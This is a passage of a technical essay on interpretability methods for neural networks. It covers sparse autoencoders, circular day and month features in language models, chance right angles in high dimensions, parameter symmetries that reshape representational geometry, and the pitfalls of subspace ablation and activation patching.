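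After the model computed a node, the node's capacity fell, but a linear probe could still recover its value with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two nodes. Chun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between information that the model retains and information ready for use. But capacity also falls when variance grows in directions unrelated to the node. A unit in the next layer can give a large weight to a direction with little variance, so low capacity doesn't show that the value has become unusable. Attention could also retrieve the value from the earlier token where the model wrote it. The model attended more to an earlier node when that node's capacity was higher ($r = 0.72$ for direct inputs), but the researchers did not intervene on attention or capacity.

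### Finding features without labels

Capacity still requires a label for every class or node. Sparse autoencoders work without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. If $x$ is the activation vector, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)$ and rebuilds the vector as $Df$. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ to minimise

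$$\lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of nonzero entries in } f),$$

with a smoother penalty in place of the count in practice. The columns of $D$, called dictionary elements, are the candidate features, and there are usually many more of them than units in the layer. In the earlier example of superposition, with three features in two units, an autoencoder with three dictionary elements could recover all three directions if the features rarely occurred together. Researchers then have to work out what each element stands for, usually from the texts that activate it.

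A single direction describes some variables poorly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Points on a circle are an example, because the horizontal coordinate limits the possible values of the vertical one.

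A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a circle with many similar dictionary elements, because using one nearby element is sparser than combining two perpendicular ones. The researchers therefore grouped elements that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the rebuilt activations. This revealed circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order, and circles in Mistral 7B for the days and the months.

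Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the order of the days is the important finding. Any set of related words might have similar directions or share a subspace. But seven points on a circle have 360 possible orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so the correct order is unlikely to appear by chance, even if a researcher picks the clearest of several planes. Twelve months have almost 20 million.

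PS would miss this structure. On a regular seven-sided figure, the steps from each day to the next point in seven different directions and add up to zero. The average cosine between two different steps is therefore −1/6, even though "one day later" is always the same rotation.

### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations, and with 144 similar prompts for months.

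| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 had the circles but scored about as well as guessing, so having a circular code is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers located the circle in the top five principal components at the token for the starting day. They then moved the activity to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the plane holds the information the model needs, the model's answer should change to fit the new day. In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector, and usually better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

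Mistral's answers also changed in an orderly way when the researchers moved its activity to points inside and outside the circle, with the angle encoding the day. When they gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday", the activity shifted towards the neighbouring day.

This is good evidence that the circle can supply the starting day in this task, but weaker evidence that the model relies only on the circle, because averaging everything else removed any other copies of the day that the model might normally use.

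The researchers also intervened on the plane found by the sparse autoencoder. They measured the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle they had fitted to the task. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03). The plane found by the unsupervised method therefore transferred better from layer 8 to layer 6.

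Finding such planes is harder when nobody knows what to look for. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features for irreducibility, and the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the scores differently, the months dropped to 105th. In the comments on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, the researchers say that of about 2,000 groups in Mistral, only the days and months seemed clearly interesting. Apollo Research warns of a streetlight effect, since circles are easy to see in a two-dimensional plot and researchers already knew them from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Other structures may be common but harder to recognise.

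### Right angles that appear by chance

A pattern found this way may also be one that almost any data would produce. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposed that language models represent hierarchies of concepts through right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", because making an animal word more likely should not change the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. The paper also proposed that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

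To test this, they used Gemma 2B's output vectors, which the model uses to score each of its 256,000 possible tokens. They estimated vectors for 957 noun and verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and found the predicted right angles.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to cases where it should have found nothing. They found right angles and polytopes for categories made of unrelated words, and even for animal categories in a random, untrained output matrix. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although Golechha and colleagues expected them to point in opposite directions. (That expectation is debatable, since a text about feelings can make both kinds of word more likely.)

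The polytopes are unsurprising because a handful of points in a space with 2,048 dimensions will almost always form one. Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron.

To see why right angles are so common, take two random directions in $n$ dimensions, each represented by a vector $u$ or $v$ of length 1. We can rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then just $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its average is zero. The squares of all $n$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/n$:

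$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions this is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Even among 1,000 random directions, the closest pair would typically be about 84 degrees apart.

Real activity rarely uses all dimensions equally. For random vectors with unequal variances, the average squared cosine is about 1 divided by the participation ratio. If the participation ratio is 10, as in the reasoning experiment, a typical cosine is about 0.32, so an angle of 71 degrees is unremarkable. Park and colleagues whiten the space, rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in all directions. This raises the participation ratio to 2,048, the full number of dimensions, and brings the angles expected by chance much closer to 90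 degrees. Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared without whitening, though they consider the whitened space the correct one.

By the same calculation, high parallelism is less likely to arise by chance when activity uses more dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 between two directions would be about nine standard deviations above chance if activity used 2,048 dimensions equally, but less than one if the participation ratio were 10.

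### Nested categories and better controls

The right angle between a category and its subcategory has a further cause. Suppose the whitened word vectors are perpendicular and all have squared length $L^2$. Let $p$ be the average of the $N$ words in a parent category and $c$ the average of any $m$ of those words. Then

$$p\cdot p = \frac{L^2}{N}, \qquad c\cdot p = \frac{L^2}{N}, \qquad (c-p)\cdot p = 0.$$

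The result holds for every subset, so if we take six unrelated words and call three of them a subcategory, we get a perfect right angle.

In the final version of their paper, Park and colleagues accounted for this by estimating the parent and child vectors from separate random selections of 70% of each category's words, so the parent's words no longer included all of the child's. With shuffled word vectors, the cosine dropped to about −0.2, while with the real ones it stayed near zero.

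A short calculation confirms that chance would give a cosine of about −0.2. With separate selections, $p\cdot p$ rises to $L^2/(0.7N)$, while $c\cdot p$ is still $L^2/N$ on average, so $(c-p)\cdot p$ becomes negative. For a child with 40% of its parent's words, the cosine is about −0.21. The cosine does not drop this way for real categories because their words share a large common component, which any sizeable sample can recover. This control is therefore good evidence that the output vectors reflect the categories, and it answers part of Golechha and colleagues' objection.

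Another of Park and colleagues' controls, which replaced each parent with a random category, is less useful. The cosines were far from zero, which they took as evidence that the right angles were not a by-product of high dimensionality. But if $c$ and a random parent $q$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $c-q$ and $q$ is −0.71, because $q$ appears in both vectors. The control would therefore give cosines far from zero even if the vectors had no meaningful structure.

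A convincing control must remove only the structure in question and keep any features of the analysis that could produce the pattern on their own.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the size of each group | The link between activations and meaning | Patterns due to group size, nesting or the search itself |
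| Random concepts | The method of estimation and any nesting of categories | Any shared meaning within a category | Right angles or polytopes that arise for any set of words |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the network learned | Patterns already present in the inputs or produced by random weights |

Shuffling must preserve the design of the study. If a researcher shuffles the words of parent and child categories separately, the categories are no longer nested, and the control cannot show the right angles that nesting produces. Researchers who pool several models should also shuffle labels only within each model, which Zeng and Wang did not do.

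Ehrlich and colleagues showed that untrained networks are a demanding control for decoding. For angles, the same control can be too lenient or too strict, because training changes how variance is spread across directions and therefore how large a cosine to expect by chance. A researcher can instead compare the measured angles with those between random directions drawn with the same covariance as the trained model's activity, which keeps the participation ratio the same.

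## When does geometry reflect what a network computes?

Controls such as shuffled labels can show that a network learned a geometric pattern, but not that its answers depend on the pattern. Some changes to a network's weights greatly alter its geometry without changing any of its answers.

### Rescaling one axis

Suppose a layer has two units with activations $s$ and $r$, which are independent variables with values of +1 or −1, and the network's output is $s + r$. The two variances are equal, so the participation ratio is 2. Now multiply the weights into unit 1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The activations become $(10s, r)$, and the output is

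$$\tfrac{1}{10}(10s) + r = s + r,$$

as before. But the variances are now 100 and 1, and the participation ratio is 1.02. Someone who kept only the first principal component, which has 99% of the variance, would miss $r$ completely, although both variables affect the output equally.

Factorisation scores can change in the same way. In the three-unit code with $c = 0.5$, normalising the activations lowered PS from 0.6 to 0. Doubling the third activation and halving its outgoing weight within the network can cause the same drop without changing the output.

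Stretching an axis never merges two points or bends a flat boundary, so without noise a linear readout can still make exactly the same dichotomies. Exactly parallel directions also stay parallel. But stretching can change the participation ratio, angles and intermediate values of PS.

### An easy and a hard feature

Training can produce a similar imbalance without any deliberate rescaling. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small feedforward networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to report the value of a single input (the easy feature), and another had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). The networks learned both perfectly, including on new lists. The two features therefore had the same role in the last hidden layer, since each determined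 one output.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict the activations in that layer from one feature at a time. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%, according to a later review of the experiments, *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

One cause is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

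Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. It can compute the XOR of $X$ and $Y$ as "either, but not both" or as "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$", and the intermediate results differ. So some of the activity used to compute the hard feature doesn't follow its final value. To include this activity, the researchers predicted the activations from all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. This alone left a large gap, but the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

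Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a feature present in a share $p$ of inputs has variance $p(1-p)$. This variance is 0.25 for a feature present in half of inputs and 0.09 for one present in 10%, so the rarer feature would explain about a third as much variance even if both shifted the activity equally far.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Some networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, a method that randomly silences units, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the network learned colour first.

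This bias distorts common analyses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, a network could still classify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Representational similarity matrices were also misleading, because two networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy features.

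A feature that accounted for little of the variance could still influence the network's answers. The researchers shifted the activity along the difference between its average with a feature present and its average with that feature absent. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other feature, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. The same is true in the rescaled example, where reversing $r$ takes a movement of 2 and reversing $s$ takes a movement of 20.

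Brains may have a similar imbalance. Han and Bonner (2026), in *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, found that the structure of perception extends beyond the leading dimensions of cortical activity.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data, to show how little a system's geometry can, in principle, reveal about what it computes. In a toy version that handles only addition, we hide the numbers 3 and 4 by adding the secret keys 6 and 9 and keeping the last digit of each sum, which gives 9 and 3. Someone without the keys can add these to get 12 and keep the 2. We then subtract the keys' total, 15, to get −13, and add 20 to return to a single digit, which gives the correct answer, 7. If the keys are random, the encrypted digits reveal nothing about the originals. Full schemes also allow multiplication,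 so a system could carry out a long calculation without ever holding an intermediate result in readable form. These schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces them. But they disprove the general claim that a system must represent a variable legibly to compute with it.

### The same function with a different shape

How much freedom does a network have to change its geometry? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this exactly for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Such a network computes $y = W_2W_1x$, and its hidden activations are $h = W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace the weights by

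$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1},$$

and the output stays the same because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. A rotation also preserves the geometry, but other choices of $Q$ can stretch or skew it. The hidden layer can also carry properties of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels them.

The researchers showed how much freedom this leaves using a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly while making the items' hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix was highly structured, but none of its structure reflected the hierarchy. They also took a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits and reshaped its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image.

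Conversely, if we freeze $W_1$ and change only $W_2$, the network computes a different function, but its hidden geometry stays the same.

Additional requirements can remove this freedom. Braun and colleagues compared four classes of network, all with the lowest possible training error:

| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
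| Least-squares | The size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared hidden activations plus squared readout weights | Unique, follows the targets |
| Minimum weight norm | All squared weights | Unique, combines targets and inputs |

Even the two unique matrices differ from each other, so two networks, one from each of the last two classes, can compute the same function and still show imperfect similarity.

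Noise can create such a requirement, but only the right kind of noise. Take one input $x$ of +1 or −1, a weight of $k$ into the hidden unit and a weight of $1/k$ out of it. Noise $\xi$ in the input changes the output to

$$\frac{1}{k}\,k\,(x + \xi) = x + \xi,$$

which is the same for every $k$. If we instead add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight, the average squared error is

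$$\sigma^2\left(k^2 + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) + \sigma^4.$$

For small noise this is about $2\sigma^2$ at $k = 1$ and $100\sigma^2$ at $k = 10$, so robustness to noise in the weights favours the balanced network. (Noise in the hidden activations would favour a large $k$, because dividing by $k$ shrinks it.)

Braun and colleagues prove more generally that robustness to input noise selects least-squares solutions, whose geometry is still nearly arbitrary, while robustness to suitably scaled parameter noise selects solutions with the minimum representation norm. Like robustness to input noise, good performance on new data doesn't determine the geometry. A network can improve on new data by changing how it responds to input directions absent from training, which leaves the hidden activations for the training inputs free to vary.

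### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Nonlinear networks can't absorb an arbitrary matrix $Q$, but they have other freedoms, which Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analysed for networks with one hidden layer. They studied a broad class of weight changes that leave the output unchanged for every possible input, and proved that these changes affect the hidden activity in only three ways:

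- Addition introduces units whose effects on the output cancel, or a unit with no outgoing weight.
- Duplication copies a unit and divides its outgoing weight among the copies.
- Scaling multiplies a unit's activation by some factor and divides its outgoing weight by the same factor.

Adding a unit and scaling its activation is enough to undo the factorised geometry of the flat code without changing the output. Let the stimulus $s$ and the rule $r$ be 0 or 1, and add a third ReLU unit with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(10(s + r - 1))$ and an outgoing weight of zero. Its activation is 10 for stimulus B under rule 2 and 0 otherwise. The stimulus now moves the activity by (1, 0, 0) under rule 1 and by (1, 0, 10) under rule 2, so its PS falls from 1 to 0.10. The participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.04, and the new unit would count as nonlinear mixed in an ANOVA.

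The similarity matrix shows why this works. Let $f_i$ be the list of unit $i$'s activations across all the inputs, written as a column. The matrix is then a sum with one term per unit, which Theiss and colleagues divide into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i \gamma_i\, f_i f_i^\top}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \gamma_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

The essential features $f_i$ contribute to the function, so every version of the network must contain them in some form. The auxiliary features $u_k$, such as the third unit above, do not contribute to it. In ReLU networks, scaling can give the weights $\gamma$ any positive values, so auxiliary features can dominate the matrix.

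Wider networks have room for more auxiliary features, so the range of possible similarities to a fixed reference, such as a brain recording, grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If none of the $P$ inputs is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, those limits are correlations arbitrarily close to +1 and −1. Images have so many pixels that the few hundred pictures in a typical experiment usually meet this condition. Reaching the limits takes at most $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ units beyond the minimum, or 27 for eight inputs. A wide enough network could therefore match almost any brain area's similarity matrix, or its opposite, without changing what it computes.

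Minimising the norm of the weights again removes most of the freedom. An auxiliary unit adds to the sum of squared weights without helping the output, so minimising the norm removes it. For an essential unit, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights is fixed, and the sum of squares is lowest when the two weights are equal in size. Each essential feature then counts in the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function.

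One ambiguity remains for ReLU units. A network can build the same nonlinear feature from a unit active on one side of a boundary, a unit active on the other side, or both. Theiss and colleagues prove that the geometry is unique if the network's function permits only one division between the two sides and the network can achieve it without extra units. All six two-unit solutions they found for XOR meet these conditions. The theorems do not extend to deeper networks, which have further freedoms across layers. Theiss and colleagues also do not claim that their three operations generate every network with the same function.

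### Which solutions does training find?

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce geometry as arbitrary as an elephant shape. Braun and colleagues point out that gradient descent in large networks is often implicitly biased toward simple, low-norm solutions, and many training methods explicitly penalise large weights. This could explain why networks often develop geometry that resembles the structure of their tasks. The abstract codes that Johnston and Fusi obtained by training on many tasks, and the separate belief subspaces in small transformers, are both consistent with this explanation.

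But training that favours low norms does not always reach the minimum. Suppose the output is $3s + r$. To minimise the squared activations plus the squared readout weights, the hidden variances of $s$ and $r$ should be in the ratio 3 to 1, like their weights in the output. With two equally strong outputs, the variances should be equal. Yet in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one, and neither feature explained much of the remaining variance. The comparison is not exact, because ReLU activations can't be negative, but so large a difference suggests these networks were far from the minimum. Other exceptions are networks with large initial weights and the trained recurrent networks that solved the same task with different dynamics.

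The difficulty of a language model's task is weak evidence that its geometry is the only one possible. Some researchers expect networks to converge on the same solution as tasks get harder, because fewer solutions exist. Theiss and colleagues argue that developers usually also make networks larger for harder tasks, and the extra width adds new ways to implement the same function.

### Removing a subspace

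Researchers can avoid relying on these assumptions by intervening on the activity. In subspace ablation, they remove the variation along a chosen set of directions. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and $\mu$ is the average activation vector, the new vector is

$$h' = h - PP^\top(h - \mu).$$

In the activations $(10s, r)$, the first axis has a hundred times the variance of the second, but ablating either one removes one variable from the output and does equal damage. Ablating the third unit that we added to the flat code doesn't change the output. Ablation can therefore distinguish geometry that affects the output from geometry that doesn't, which no measure of shape can do.

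A negative ablation result can be misleading. Removing a subspace that mattered in the intact model may change little because other components can make up for the loss, as with the disabled attention heads.

A positive result can also mislead. The subspace may overlap with directions that carry other variables, or the new vector may be unlike any the model normally produces, so that later layers fail for unrelated reasons. Outlier units raised the same concern about AlKhamissi and colleagues' ablations. Even without these problems, a loss of accuracy shows only that the subspace carried something important, not necessarily the rule. To show that it carried the rule, a researcher needs to change the rule's value and predict the model's new answer.

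### Copying activity from another run

Activation patching does this by copying activity from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activations during this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component can determine which landmark's location the model recalls.

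Subspace patching copies only part of the vector. To copy the activity along a direction $v$ of length 1 from run A into run B, the researcher computes

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

In the running example, $v$ could be the rule direction, estimated only from trials with stimulus A. If copying the component along $v$ from a rule 2 trial into a rule 1 trial reverses the response to both A and B, the network can use that direction under both stimuli. This tests whether the network's use of a direction generalizes across conditions, just as CCGP tests whether a decoder generalizes across them. Because the copied values come from a real run, the size of the patch adjusts to the scale of the network's activations. Patching $s$ in the activations $(10s, r)$ has the same effect on the output as patching it did before the rescaling.

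Even so, a successful patch can create a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a three-unit linear network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 can affect the output but is zero for every input. Only unit 3 transmits the input to the output. If we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the axes of units 1 and 2, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output changes from 1 to 5. The patch uses the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2, so the result looks perfect even though unit 3 is unchanged.

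The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 on a task where the model completes a sentence with the name of the other person mentioned. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. They swapped the order of the two names and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

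| Location | Whole vector | Trained direction | Trained direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of one MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the whole vector slightly helped the model, but patching one direction removed almost half of its preference. Most of this effect vanished once Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no path to the output. In the residual stream, the effect largely remained, and other experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction. They therefore recommend patching in the residual stream.

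Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the examples found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The toy network partly supports them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of the genuine one. The distinction is less arbitrary in the MLP, where the fixed outgoing weights determine which directions are disconnected.

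### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole vector at the same place. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs' activation vectors and $w$ describes how sensitive the output is to each unit, the whole patch changes the output by about $w\cdot\Delta$. For any complete set of perpendicular directions $d_i$ of length 1,

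$$w\cdot\Delta = \sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta),$$

so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the other directions together push the output back.

In the toy network, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Patching all three units changes the output by 4, as does patching only the illusory direction or only unit 3. Patching the direction perpendicular to both changes it by −4. The direction with the largest effect lies midway between $\Delta$ and $w$, and patching it changes the output by 8.3, more than twice the effect of the full patch. A training method that rewards larger effects will tend to find this direction, whether or not it corresponds to a variable.

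This happens in language models too. Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS to find a sentiment direction in a small Qwen model, and patching that direction just before the output had about three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they changed only DAS's training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

In six models, patching the whole vector had no clear effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region, even when another region was patched too. At 4,300 of these, patching along a direction trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) still changed the output significantly. Much of the effect came through attention, because a trained patch can make later tokens attend to a place they would otherwise ignore. A DAS map of where a model appears to hold a variable could therefore include many places that don't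 normally influence the answer.

Patching the whole vector can also miss real contributions, because two of them could cancel out and make a location look inactive. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to explain their results, because the cancellation would have to happen in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

Geometry can make patching more trustworthy by supplying a direction that was not trained for its effect. Excluding one task where the comparison did not apply, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along the difference between two class averages had, in total, 88% of the effect of patching the whole vector, with no sign of the inflation that DAS produced. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) similarly argues for choosing subspaces that vary as independently as possible, so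 that activity from different runs can be combined without producing vectors that the model would never encounter. A CCGP or PS analysis could supply candidate directions in the same way.

Such a search can still miss part of the mechanism. In the preprint of their review, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers usually use tools that favour high-variance features to choose what to patch. A strong patch along one direction can also overwhelm other contributions and make that direction look like the only mechanism. They recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts of that behaviour the known directions can't explain. In their own networks, this check would quickly reveal the hard feature, because patching the most prominent direction never changes the answer to the harder question.
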